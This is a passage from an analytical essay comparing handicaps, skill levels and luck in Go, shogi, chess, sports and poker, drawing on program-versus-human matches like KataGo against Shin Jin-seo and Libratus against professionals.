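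More computing power for KataGo would probably change these numbers only slowly. In the forum thread *KataGo : How many stones ?*, a member had KataGo, searching 8,000 positions a move, give three stones to a version limited to 35. The limited version won six games to four, so searching about 230 times as many positions was worth a little less than three stones. The test had only ten games, and two were decided by half a point.

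A program that modelled human mistakes might be able to give larger handicaps. KataGo has an advantage over earlier Go programs in handicap games because it estimates the final margin as well as the chance of winning, so it can still tell good moves from bad ones when it is far behind. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm behind KataGo's early development, gives this as a reason for its popularity online. But Shin thought KataGo was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when behind. Leela's odds networks for chess train against imitations of human players to learn which risks to take. The GreenSpot organisers make a similar argument about Go, where programs learn mainly by playing opponents like themselves. If a comparable network helped in Go as much as it did in chess, two or three stones would be too low an estimate of the handicap a program could give.

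### The shogi ladder

In shogi, each side has 20 pieces on a board of 9 by 9 squares: a king, a rook, a bishop, nine pawns, and pairs of gold generals, silver generals, knights and lances. A lance moves any distance straight forward and can't go back. The stronger player gives a handicap by removing pieces and, except at the smallest handicap, moves first. The Japan Shogi Association recommends these handicaps for amateurs:

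| Difference in rank | Stronger player's handicap |
|---|---|
| 1 | The weaker player moves first |
| 2 | Left lance |
| 3 | Bishop |
| 4 | Rook |
| 5 | Rook and left lance |
| 6 or 7 | Two pieces: rook and bishop |
| 8 or 9 | Four pieces: rook, bishop and both lances |
| 10 or more | Six pieces: rook, bishop, both lances and both knights |

Teachers give beginners larger handicaps. In an eight-piece handicap, the stronger player also gives up both silvers, and in a ten-piece handicap both golds as well, which leaves a king and nine pawns. In the most extreme version, only the king remains.

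A chess player giving a handicap like the four-piece one would have little hope against anyone competent. Shogi allows such handicaps because players keep the pieces they capture and can later place them on almost any empty square instead of making a normal move. The weaker player can't capture the missing pieces, but the stronger player can capture the weaker player's.

Suppose the stronger side starts without a rook and later captures one. In chess, the rook count goes from one against two to one against one, but in shogi it goes from none against one to one against none. A single mistake by the opponent therefore cancels the deficit in chess and reverses it in shogi. In the random-walk model, winning a piece moves the lead twice as far in shogi as in chess, so the stronger player needs fewer mistakes from the opponent to catch up.

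Exchanges in shogi also don't simplify the game as they do in chess, because both players put the traded pieces back on the board, often next to the enemy king. The side that is behind therefore keeps enough force to attack, and whoever checkmates first wins regardless of material.

Even top shogi professionals once played each other at a handicap. In the 1956 Osho title match, Kozo Masuda won the first three games on level terms against Yasuharu Oyama, who held shogi's most prestigious title, Meijin. The rules then forced Masuda to play without one of his lances, and he won that game too. Established professionals now rarely play each other at a handicap, and when they do, it is usually a lance.

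No shogi program appears to have played a public handicap series against leading professionals like those Leela and KataGo played. The closest equivalent is a pair of new handicaps that computer shogi organisers devised in 2017 to give other programs a chance against Ponanza, the reigning champion. In one, the challenger started with its rook and bishop already promoted, which experts considered about as large a handicap as a missing rook. Shogi therefore has no figure for people against programs that can be compared with two stones in Go or a knight in chess.

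### Comparing the three games

Go has the most skill levels of the three games by most counts, although its lead over chess is small or even doubtful when both counts start from comparable beginners. If depth determined how large a handicap skill can overcome, one might expect Go players to overcome larger handicaps, measured in levels. The table takes Kaufman's estimates of the opponents he would play evenly at various odds, when he was rated about 2400, and converts the rating gaps into levels. The last column shows how many stones an amateur 7 dan would give a player that many levels weaker, under the European formula.

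| Chess odds | Rating gap | Skill levels | Equivalent Go handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 600 | 8.5 | 4 stones |
| Rook | 800 | 11.4 | 6 stones |
| Two knights | 1000 | 14.2 | 8 stones |
| Rook and knight | 1200 | 17.0 | 10 or 11 stones |
| Queen | 1400 | 19.9 | 13 or 14 stones |

Go handicaps usually stop at nine stones, which a 7 dan could give to a player about 15 levels weaker. Queen odds span about 20 levels in Kaufman's case, so the customary handicaps in chess are at least as large as those in Go. This comparison relies on one player's guesses about rapid chess and a formula for slower Go, but it shows no sign of the large advantage for Go suggested by Robertie's count of 40 levels for Go and 14 for chess.

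The comparison is similar when programs play the best humans. Two stones against Shin are worth about six levels by Labelle's figure for professionals, or more than 11 by KataGo's own 99% estimate. In chess, the grandmaster estimates put a pawn and two moves at 8.5 levels and a knight at almost 16. Kaufman thinks Leela can now give a knight to a player rated 2600 in slow games, and Blass guesses that the limit against the very best players is between two pawns and a knight. By these estimates, the chess handicaps are equal or larger, though some of that may be due to Leela's special training.

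Go has many levels mainly because ratings spread out near the top. A leading professional is 38 levels and about 28 stones above a 20 kyu player, and 21 of those levels but only eight of those stones are above 1 dan. Strong players are consistent enough to turn a small advantage in points into frequent wins, so each stone covers more levels among them.

In chess, too, the Elo value of a pawn rises with skill. Labelle fitted a curve to Kaufman's estimates and the results of odds matches, which gives a pawn's value as 26.59 × e^(R/1020) for players rated R. By this formula, a pawn is worth about 71 points at 1000, 189 at 2000 and 414 at 2800. This almost sixfold increase is close to the increase in the value of a Go stone between 9 kyu and 7 dan. Labelle's curve is steeper than Kaufman's square rule, but neither makes skill levels proportional to material.

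Shogi is the clearest case of a game whose handicaps look too large for its depth. Cauwet and colleagues count fewer levels for shogi than for chess and Mérő counted more, but either difference is too small to explain why a shogi player can remove six of 20 pieces, including the two strongest, and still beat a player ten ranks lower. The rule that lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own explains it much better. Players sometimes equate the six-piece handicap with queen odds in chess and nine stones in Go, which is a reasonable rule of thumb for teachers. But the Japanese scale doesn't specify winning percentages, so converting it into levels requires separate data on how often one rank beats the next.

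### What custom can and cannot show

Two players can find by trial and error the handicap that makes them even. If they add a stone when one keeps losing and remove one when the other does, they will settle near the right number without any theory of the game. Generations of players have done this, and their experience supports the view that skill can compensate for a head start in small, regular steps, at every level from beginner to professional.

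Evidence on how many rating points a handicap stone is worth in Go is limited. Measuring this requires results from both level and handicap games, and players who have found their proper handicap have little reason to play without it. Tournaments add few useful games, since many organisers set handicaps well below the full difference in rank. Sensei's Library describes the European data on handicap games as noisy and much sparser than the data on level games.

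A contributor to *Revised European go ratings* notes that players in some countries decide their own rank promotions, while in others the national association decides. If a player claims a rank at least two grades higher than any they have claimed before, the European system resets their rating to match. The system also counts handicap games, partly to keep ratings in line with ranks, and its formula assumes that a stone equals 100 rating points. European statistics will therefore tend to show that a rank is worth one stone, even if the true value is somewhat different.

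Professional ranks follow a different scale. The European Go Federation places successive professional dan grades only 30 points apart, so a professional 9 dan is nominally 2.4 stones stronger than a professional 1 dan. In shogi, a professional 1 dan is slightly stronger than an amateur 5 dan and would give an amateur 1 dan a handicap of a rook and a lance.

Pride affects the choice of handicap. Yoonyoung Kim kept losing to KataGo at three stones but didn't like the idea of moving to four. Knowledge of handicap play matters too, since shogi players study special openings for each standard handicap, and someone who has learned them benefits more from a handicap than an equally strong player who hasn't. Associations also revise their handicap scales. An earlier Japanese scale set a bishop handicap for a difference of two ranks, while the current one sets a lance handicap.

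## How far the best human play is from perfect play

A program can overcome a handicap only if its opponent makes mistakes, so the largest handicap it can give the best humans and still win depends on how far they are from perfect play. Nobody can directly measure this distance, called the player's headroom, because the perfect move is unknown in most positions. Researchers and players have estimated it by comparing human moves with an engine's, by extrapolating the progress of engines, and by guessing how many stones a perfect Go player could give a professional.

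### Judging moves with an engine

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) set out to rate chess players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A professional may play only 50 games a year, but these contain about 1,500 decisions that matter, a much better sample. They collected games between players with nearly equal ratings, in groups from 1600 to 2700, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. For each group, they then fitted a sensitivity, which describes how well players tell the best move from slightly worse ones, and a consistency, which describes how reliably they avoid bad moves.

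From these two numbers, Regan calculated the average error that each group would make on the same set of positions and drew a straight line through the results for players rated 2200 to 2700:

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A chess player's average error is measured in pawns per move and scaled down when one side is ahead. An average error of 0.0572 corresponds to a rating of 2689, and 0.0883 to 2210. A player who made no errors would be rated 3571, so Regan concluded in 2012 that perfect play has a rating under 3600.

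The formula works well for human players. In the strongest tournaments, where the average rating was 2760, he analysed 51,962 moves and got an intrinsic rating of 2742. FIDE uses his system to catch players who get help from engines, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). Estimating a rating for perfect play, however, requires extending the line almost 900 points past the strongest players in the data.

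Engines have since passed 3571. The best were rated a little over 3200 in 2012, and Regan's notes for a recent seminar, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), imply a rating in the 3600s for Stockfish 17. Engine ratings and human ratings come from different pools, so this doesn't strictly refute the estimate. But the estimate also depends heavily on how one measures errors:

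| Regan's data and measure | Rating at the perfect score |
|---|---|
| 2012: scaled errors, judged by Rybka 3 | 3571 |
| 2016: raw errors, judged by Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 | at most 3200 |
| 2016: scaled errors, same games and engines | about 3400 |
| Second half of 2024: scaled errors | 3193 |
| 2025: share of moves that match the engine's first choice | above 5000 |

The second row comes from nearly three million positions, and the line fits them almost perfectly. Regan wrote in *When Data Serves Turkey* that he could have stopped there and announced a rating of 3200 for perfect play. But the two engines that judged the moves already had higher published ratings, 3337 and 3354. In the last row, a perfect match is too strict a standard, because strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time.

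The engines used to judge the moves also make mistakes. Rybka 3 searched to a depth at which it probably played at 2650 to 2700 strength, no better than the best players it was judging. Regan estimates that his current setup plays at 3100 to 3200 and says its results become less precise above about 3100. When a player finds a better move than the engine does, the method counts it as an error. Regan tested ten games that the program AlphaZero won against Stockfish in 2017, and AlphaZero's average error was 0.019 pawns with Komodo as judge and 0.023 with Stockfish. We can't tell from these figures whether AlphaZero or the judge was wrong.

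One reader of *When Data Serves Turkey* argued that the line therefore ends at the judging engine's rating, not at perfection. Regan partly agreed, but replied that stronger engines and deeper searches had usually lowered the end point, whereas this explanation predicts that they would raise it. Another reader suggested that noise in the measured errors flattens the line and lowers its end point. That would explain why the scaled errors, which are less noisy, give a higher end point.

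Average error also depends on the kind of game. In games 10 to 29 of their 1984 title match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had a combined intrinsic rating of 3002, nearly 300 points above their official ratings. Nineteen of those 20 games were draws. Quiet games give players fewer chances to make mistakes, so the same player can look much closer to perfect in one match than in another.

### Engine progress and the effect of draws

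The second approach starts from the best engines and estimates how far they are from perfect play. Stockfish was rated about 3350 in 2016, 3537 in 2020, and in the 3600s by 2025. Its gains have slowed, which could mean that it is close to perfect play, but draws would also slow its rating gains.

In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a difference of only 100 rating points, or about one and a half skill levels. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts expect, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids decisive mistakes.

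If engine A beats engine B twice in 100 games and draws the rest, it scores 51% and leads by seven Elo points. Now suppose they start from positions in which one side is close to winning, and take turns playing that side. If A wins 60% of its games with the better side, B wins 40% of its own, and all other games are drawn, A scores 55% overall and leads by 35 points, five times as many as before. The encyclopedia article *Elo rating* states more generally that beyond a certain strength, differences in skill only show up from starting positions that are almost lost for one side.

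Regan uses the effect of draws to derive an upper limit on ratings. He calls a strategy top-class if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, for instance by drawing half its games and losing the rest. Under the Elo formula, no opponent can be rated more than 191 points above such a strategy, a margin he rounds to 200. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class at slow time controls. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated higher than the 3800s. He considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for perfect play.

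This limit is reliable only if its assumption holds. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan assumed that the best engines of the day could score 10–15% against any strategy. That added 300 to 380 points to a rating of 3226 and gave a limit of 3500 to 3600. The estimate rose as engines improved, but another list already rated the same Stockfish above 3400, so some of the increase comes from the choice of list. The assumption can also be false. KataGo, for example, scored far less than 25% against Wang and colleagues' adversary. Regan requires engines to vary their moves a little because an opponent who knows a program in advance can steer it towards positions it misplays.

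His older argument, based on how rarely a human might draw against a perfect player, has the same weakness. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he supposed that Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, could draw two such games in a hundred, but nobody knows whether he could.

Peter Gerdes, commenting on *Truth From Zero?*, questioned whether perfect play has a rating. A perfect player can choose any move that keeps the draw, including dull ones that make the opponent's task easy. Against strong engines, such a player might draw almost every game and end up with a rating close to theirs. Another perfect player who always picked the drawing move most likely to cause a mistake would be rated higher. Regan avoids the problem by setting one limit for all possible opponents.

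Extrapolating draw rates doesn't settle how highly perfect play would be rated, because the estimates differ widely. A straight line through Berg's draw rates for equally rated engines reaches 100% at a rating of about 3750. A reader of *When Data Serves Turkey* applied the same idea to other data and calculated that perfect play must be rated at least 5200.

In Go, a half point in the komi rules out draws, and programs' rating leads over people are much larger than in chess. Regan noted in 2017 that the program AlphaGo Zero was rated 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans. AlphaZero's lead was also over 1,500 in shogi but under 700 in chess, a difference he attributes to draws. These leads come largely from games between programs, though, and even in chess, according to *Giraffe* (2015), there are too few officially rated games between people and engines to link their ratings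 well.

### How many stones from God

Go players have long used handicap stones to describe the same distance, and they call the perfect player God. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which reports that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly said he wouldn't bet his life against God with fewer than four stones. According to a poster in *Human level far below the optimum* who was quoting from memory, another old saying, "I can play God on three stones", may come from the Japanese professional Otake Hideo.

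These guesses have held up surprisingly well. Against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo needs about two stones in slow games, and most other leading players probably need three.

But professionals have improved since Wilcox wrote. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from programs, humans would have struggled even with three stones. Shin's practice games support Park's view. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that Shin at first couldn't win a single game with two stones against a program about as strong as KataGo, but began winning more as he prepared. If the older professionals were further from perfect play than Shin, three stones were probably too few for them.

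KataGo isn't perfect either. Against Shin, it had 20 seconds a move, enough to examine 26,000 variations according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In the tests described in *Analysing KataGo* (2024), it succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against a program that solves positions exactly. Perfect play could therefore be worth another stone or more over KataGo. A reasonable guess is that Shin is three stones from perfect play, give or take at least one.

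### Headroom in skill levels

The table converts these estimates into skill levels of 70.4 Elo points. The chess rows use a rating of 2800 for the best human. In Go, a point of territory is worth 21.6 Elo points based on Labelle's figure for professionals, but about 43 based on KataGo's estimate that Shin started with a 99% chance of winning.

| Estimate | Elo points above the best human | Skill levels |
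|---|---|---|
| Chess, perfect play at 3500 | 700 | 10 |
| Chess, perfect play at 3800 | 1000 | 14 |
| Chess, perfect play at 4000 | 1200 | 17 |
| Go, two stones | 400–800 | 6–11 |
| Go, three stones | 700–1400 | 10–20 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero's lead in 2017 | over 1500 | over 21 |

The best current figures are therefore about 14 levels for chess, with a plausible range of 10 to 17, and 10 to 20 levels for Go. The two-stone row shows the gap between Shin and KataGo, so it is a minimum for the gap to perfect play. A forum estimate in *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* (2022) puts two stones at about 450 points, close to the lower end of that row.

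AlphaGo Zero's lead is hard to reconcile with Shin's results. If a lead of 1,500 Elo points amounts to only two stones, each point of territory is worth about 80 Elo points, nearly four times Labelle's figure. Either the ratings of programs overstate their lead over people, or a point of territory is worth far more when both players are very strong. The second explanation is quite possible. One poster in *Human level far below the optimum* argues that a player could be more than 1,000 Elo points below perfect play and still be too strong for a perfect player to give them even one stone.

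### The limit on handicaps

The points that KataGo recovered from Shin give a rough idea of the limit that headroom sets in Go. KataGo gained 14 and 7 points in the games Shin won, and 47 by the time he resigned in the first game. The average is 23 points, or about two and a quarter handicap stones. Shin's actual errors were larger, because KataGo also gave away points that a perfect opponent would have kept. But the first game inflates the average, because players who are behind take risks that often lose them more points.

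Shin's estimates of his own chances show how much the total depends on the opponent. Before the match he gave himself less than a 10% chance if a game turned into a fight and 60–70% if he could take it into the endgame. A program that is good at starting fights could make him lose more points than a perfect player that doesn't favor any kind of game. The limit is his headroom in the hardest positions an opponent can steer him into.

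The rook-odds games in Jerusalem allow a similar calculation for chess. Under the published formulas behind Lichess's accuracy scores, a player who is four pawns ahead, which is Kaufman's value for a rook, has an 81% chance of winning. The calculation assumes that the human makes 40 moves of equal quality and that Leela never gives back any winning chances it gains.

| Human's accuracy | Winning chance lost per move | Lost in 40 moves | Left at the end |
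|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.7 points | 27 points | 54% |
| 94% | 1.4 points | 55 points | 26% |
| 91% | 2.1 points | 84 points | none |

The human stays ahead only with an accuracy above about 96.5%, close to the 97% that Leela Chess Zero reports as the lowest accuracy of any human winner. The calculation is too crude to expect such a close match, because it leaves out that Lichess gives some moves more weight than others and that Leela gives back part of its gains.

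The same formulas give the largest handicap a player can receive. Someone who averages 97% accuracy over 40 moves loses 27 points of winning chance, so no opponent could give that player more than a 77% chance at the start and still expect to catch up. That is a lead of 3.3 pawns, between a knight and a rook on Kaufman's scale. At 98% accuracy, the limit drops to about two pawns. One percentage point of accuracy moves the limit by more than a pawn, and neither engine evaluations nor a player's consistency is precise enough to determine it that closely. Blass's guess for the very best players is similar, between two pawns and a knight.

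### What only a solution could settle

In a solved game, the result of every position is known. The closest chess has to this is its seven-piece endgame tables, which include some wins that take more than 500 moves. Regan has suggested testing programs on these endgames, or on invented games that are small enough to solve but too large for a program to work out during play. Such tests could show how often a strong program gets the result wrong in those positions, but not how often it does so in a chess middlegame with 25 pieces.

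An engine can often show that a human move was a mistake by finding a winning reply, but it can't show that a move was correct, because a stronger engine might find a reply it missed. Handicap matches have the same limitation. Shin's loss in the first game proves that a program can sometimes beat him when he has a two-stone handicap, but however many games he won with three stones, they wouldn't prove that nothing could beat him at that handicap. Estimates from play can therefore give a lower bound on the gap between the best human play and perfect play, but every upper bound, including Regan's, depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

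A table giving the result of every chess position under perfect play would identify every human error, but it would not show the largest handicap a program could overcome against a particular person. That also depends on which losing moves the person would fail to punish.

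## Luck and hidden information in poker, sport and other games

Lucky dice can let a losing backgammon player win even against perfect play, and most contests outside board games also involve some luck. In his 2012 book *The Success Equation*, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin places activities on a continuum from pure luck, such as roulette, to pure skill, such as chess. He told Knowledge at Wharton that luck exists when something good or bad happens to a person or organisation and it is reasonable to think it could have turned out differently. He counts everything within a person's control, including hard work, as skill.

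### How much of a season's record is luck

If every game in a league were a coin flip, some teams would still finish with better records than others. Over n games, a team's share of wins would have a variance of 0.25/n. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes how Mauboussin divides this variance by the actual variance of the teams' records to get the proportion due to luck. According to O'Reilly's *Some Sports Have All the Luck*, the baseball analyst Tom Tango was the first to separate luck from skill this way.

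PBS's *Why does luck play such a big role in hockey games* puts luck's share at about 12% in the NBA (basketball) and 53% in the NHL (ice hockey). Teams in both leagues play 82 games, so luck alone would give their win rates a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviations must therefore be about 16 points in basketball and 7.6 in hockey.

These shares depend on the length of the season. If basketball teams played only 16 games, luck's share would rise from 12% to 41%, and hockey teams would have to play about 680 games to bring theirs down to 12%. A fairer comparison is the number of games after which luck and skill contribute equally, which is about 11 in basketball and 92 in hockey. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) gives 74 for baseball. Adding that many games to a baseball team's record, half of them wins, helps to estimate how good the team really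 is. A team that won 100 games and lost 62 would then have a record of 137–99, which lowers its winning percentage from 62% to 58%.

*Ludometrics* objects that a team's win rate depends on which opponents it faced, and that the method needs the balanced schedules of professional leagues. *Luck is hard to beat* (2017) uses almost the same calculation, subtracting luck's share from one to get a skill coefficient. Basketball had the highest coefficient, followed by volleyball, soccer and handball. This is probably because basketball and volleyball games contain many scoring events, so a weaker team seldom stays lucky to the end. In the random-walk model, a weaker team is likewise less likely to win a longer game.

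### Chess mixed with coin flips

Card players have no league tables, but courts still have to decide which card games count as gambling. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, compared games by how widely their players' ratings spread. They started every player at zero, updated the ratings after each match with the Elo formula, and chose the update size that best predicted each game's results. If a game is pure chance, everyone's rating stays near zero. They replaced a random half of the results in 4.25 million chess games with coin flips, and used the spread of ratings in this "50%-chess" as the dividing line between skill and luck.

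The table covers players with at least 25 matches. The last column gives the number of matches after which a player one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of being ahead.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
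| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Yahtzee | 21 | 53% | 127 |

Poker came out about equal to chess with three quarters of the results replaced by coin flips. Each poker match was a two-player tournament with a $3.50 entry fee, played until one player had all the chips, so the 105 matches are tournaments, not single hands. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* describes the better player as "75 per cent more likely" to be ahead after about a hundred games, but a 75% chance makes that player three times as likely to be ahead as the opponent.

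50%-chess is a less natural benchmark than it sounds, because its rating spread is about a quarter of that of chess, not half. The flips halve the favourite's advantage in each pairing, and the calibration also makes the updates much smaller, so ratings move away from zero more slowly. The same slowness probably makes poker look luckier than it is. The spread in poker was only 6 points among all players, 23 among those with at least 25 matches and 31 among those with at least 100, compared with 124, 172 and 188 in chess. Even among players with at least 100 matches, poker's spread was well below that of 50%-chess, which had risen to 57.

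*ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) criticises the study by Duersch and colleagues for ignoring the cards that players were dealt and for using few Skat games. In every two-player game that Duersch and colleagues tested, a player's past results predicted the next one. The effect in poker was small but far too consistent to be an accident, so they don't claim that poker is pure chance.

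In fantasy sports, participants pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from the athletes' performances. In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) tested two seasons of contests on the website FanDuel for signs of skill. People tend to quit after a losing streak, which lowers the win rates of those who play little, so Getty and colleagues left out everyone's last five games. The least active players still won only 48% of the time, against 61% for the most active. However, the most active group was perhaps only one player in ten thousand.

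Getty and colleagues also generated random line-ups that spent at least 85% of the permitted budget. Real participants beat these line-ups 62% to 95% of the time, least often in hockey and most often in basketball. This shows that choices matter, but a random line-up is a weak opponent. FanDuel partly funded the work and had a legal interest in the answer, though it had no editorial control.

### How often the better team wins

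Betting odds allow a cleaner comparison of sports because they don't depend on season length. In *How often does the best team win*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) converted the odds for nearly every game in four American leagues between 2006 and 2016 into probabilities, checked them against the results, and estimated each team's strength week by week. They then paired teams at random on neutral ground. The first column of figures below gives the better team's median chance of winning these pairings, and the second gives a home team's average chance of beating an equal opponent. The last two columns follow from the Elo formula.

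| League | Better team wins on neutral ground | Home team beats an equal | Rating value of playing at home | Better team wins away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (basketball) | 67% | 62% | 85 points | 55% |
| NFL (American football) | 64% | 59% | 63 points | 55% |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 57% | 56% | 38 points | 52% |
| MLB (baseball) | 56% | 54% | 28 points | 52% |

Playing away is a handicap worth three times as many rating points in basketball as in baseball, but the typical gap between two basketball teams is also about three times as large, 123 points against 42. The better team is therefore still a slight favourite away from home in all four leagues. Luck reduces the value of the handicap and the value of skill by similar proportions, as the coin flips did in coin-chess.

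The better team is more likely to win a longer series. With the chances in the table, the better basketball team wins a best-of-seven series 83% of the time, and the better baseball team 63%. Lopez and colleagues simulated whole tournaments and found that baseball would need series of about 75 games to reward the best teams as reliably as the basketball playoffs do. The chances in the table lead to a similar result, with the better baseball team winning a 75-game series 85% of the time.

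Baseball's long season makes up for some of this. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team finishes with the best record 31% of the time in baseball, which has 162 games a season, and 30% in American football, which had 16. In basketball the figure is 45%.

### When everyone is good

These figures describe teams in leagues that choose their players carefully. Mauboussin calls the result the paradox of skill, meaning that luck decides more as everyone improves. He took the idea from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked why no baseball player since Ted Williams in 1941 had hit safely in over 40% of attempts across a season. Gould argued that better recruitment and coaching had narrowed the gap between the best players and the average. Running, which involves little luck, shows the same narrowing. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus skill in investing*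 (2012), the Olympic men's marathon winner was about 25 minutes faster in 2008 than in 1932, while the gap between first and twentieth place fell from 40 minutes to nine.

With 74 games as baseball's break-even point, the variance method attributes 31% of the variation in records over a 162-game season to luck. Halving the spread of skill among teams would raise luck's share to 65%, even if the game, the length of the season and the quality of the average team stayed the same.

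*Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulated knockout tournaments in which talent and luck both affected each match. Almost every winner had better-than-average luck in nearly every round. The winners were very talented, but not always the most talented, because by the last rounds the remaining players were nearly equal.

The two sets of ratings are also risky to compare because the players were selected differently. On the Elo scale, Lopez and colleagues' estimates for baseball teams have a standard deviation of about 32 points, close to the 29 for Skat. But the Skat players were ordinary users of a gaming website, whereas the baseball teams are all made up of professionals near the top of their sport. An amateur team would hardly ever beat any of them. Duersch and colleagues similarly note that their own method would classify chess as a game of chance if every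 player in the data were equally good.

In chess, the average rating gap between two opponents was 0.66 standard deviations, because tournaments match people of similar strength. In two-player poker it was 1.32, because strong players look for weak ones. Professionals can make a living from a game that is mostly luck by choosing weaker opponents and playing many matches at once.

### How many hands it takes to show an edge

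In no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker online, each player holds two hidden cards and shares five face-up cards with the others. Between deals, players can bet up to all the chips in front of them. The unit for win rates is the big blind, the larger of two forced bets that start each hand.

In January 2017 the program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 two-player hands against four professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.147 a hand. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, a round number for games with large stacks, the random-walk formula gives Libratus's chance of being ahead after a given number of hands.

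| Hands played | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Typical luck (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 15 | 50.4% |
| 500 (a long session) | 74 | 335 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 735 | 1,061 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 14,700 | 4,743 | 99.9% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the results of single hands don't follow a bell curve, and a player who folds often can win fewer than half the pots and still make money. Over a long session, Libratus would lose to professionals about four times in ten. It needs about 28,000 hands for a 95% chance of being ahead. A player with a third of its edge needs nine times as many, about 250,000.

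The gap between the best and worst ordinary players shows up in far fewer hands than the gap between Libratus and its professional opponents. Duersch and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a player from the top 1% needed about 1,500 hands for a 75% chance of being ahead of one from the bottom 1%. Libratus would need about 4,700 hands for the same chance against the professionals.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played against five professionals at a time. In 2019 they reported a win rate of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. If results at such a table have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand, the standard error over 10,000 hands is 10 big blinds per 100 hands, twice the win rate. They therefore used a statistical method that removes part of the luck of the cards from each result, and reported a standard error of 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands.

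### Two effects of hidden cards

Hidden information is different from luck, though it is often treated as a form of it. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024), which relies partly on data from gaming companies, treats randomisation and observability as features that a designer could vary independently.

| | Players see everything | Something is hidden |
|---|---|---|
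| No dice or shuffled cards | Chess, Go | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Dice or shuffled cards | Backgammon | Poker, rummy, Skat |

Hidden cards add chance because a player can make the best decision on the available evidence and still face a stronger hand. The game theorists Peter Borm and Ben van der Genugten imagine a player who knows exactly which cards will come. They measure chance by how much that player would outperform an expert, and skill by how much the expert outperforms a beginner. Duersch and colleagues note that the method has worked only for simplified versions of poker.

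Secrecy's second effect is to let a player mislead an opponent. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and there is one round of betting left. Anna's hand is equally likely to beat Ben's or lose to it, and she can bet 100 or nothing. If Ben could see her cards, he would fold whenever she had the better hand and call whenever she bluffed, so she would win 50 chips on average. With her cards hidden, she can bet all her winning hands and half of her losing ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. Ben must risk 100 chips to win 200, so he does equally well on average by calling or folding, and Anna wins 75 chips on average in either case. The cards are the same whether or not Ben can see them, so the extra 25 chips come from secrecy alone.

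Anna can win even more if she can predict Ben. If he never calls, she can bluff with every losing hand and win 100 chips on average. If he always calls, she can stop bluffing and also win 100. As in rock-paper-scissors, she can guarantee a result with balanced play or give up that guarantee to exploit a habit. Libratus mostly aimed for balance, so its win rate doesn't show how much more a program could win by modelling particular opponents.

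Match organisers can reduce the luck of the deal while keeping the cards hidden. In the Libratus match, they dealt the same cards twice, with the program and a professional swapping seats the second time, so that a run of good cards helped both sides. This doesn't remove all the luck. The website that supplied Duersch and colleagues' Yahtzee data gives both players identical dice rolls, yet Yahtzee ratings spread no more widely than poker ratings. Players have to choose before they see the next roll, so a good choice can still turn out badly.

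### Handicaps in games with a lot of luck

Suppose Libratus has 100 hands left, in which it would win 15 big blinds on average, though luck typically moves the result by 150 either way. If it starts 20 big blinds behind, it has a 49% chance of finishing ahead, compared with 45% for a player who is only as good as the opponent. If it starts 200 behind, the chances are 11% and 9%. In a game this short, a 20-blind deficit makes little difference, and Libratus's skill adds only about 2 percentage points to its chance of overcoming a 200-blind deficit.

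A cash game can continue for much longer, and money then works differently from an extra rook. Neither player can lose more in one hand than they have on the table, so an opponent with a hundred times as much money can't use most of it in that hand. The extra money buys more time to recover from bad luck, but it doesn't improve the cards. Let S be the skilled player's money, L the opponent's, m the average gain per hand and s the standard deviation. If they play until one of them has everything, the skilled player's chance is about

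(1 − e^(−aS)) / (1 − e^(−a(S + L))), where a = 2m/s².

The table uses Libratus's win rate and amounts in big blinds.

| Program's money | Opponent has 200 | Opponent has 2,000 | Opponent has unlimited money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56% | 24% | 23% |
| 530 | 81% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 93% | 93% |

With 530 big blinds or more, the program has at least an even chance against an opponent with any amount of money. The first row is the least reliable because the formula assumes small wins and losses on each hand, but a player can lose 200 big blinds in one hand. The result also assumes that the opponent keeps playing. Winning 2,000 big blinds takes nearly 14,000 hands on average, and an opponent who is losing steadily can leave.

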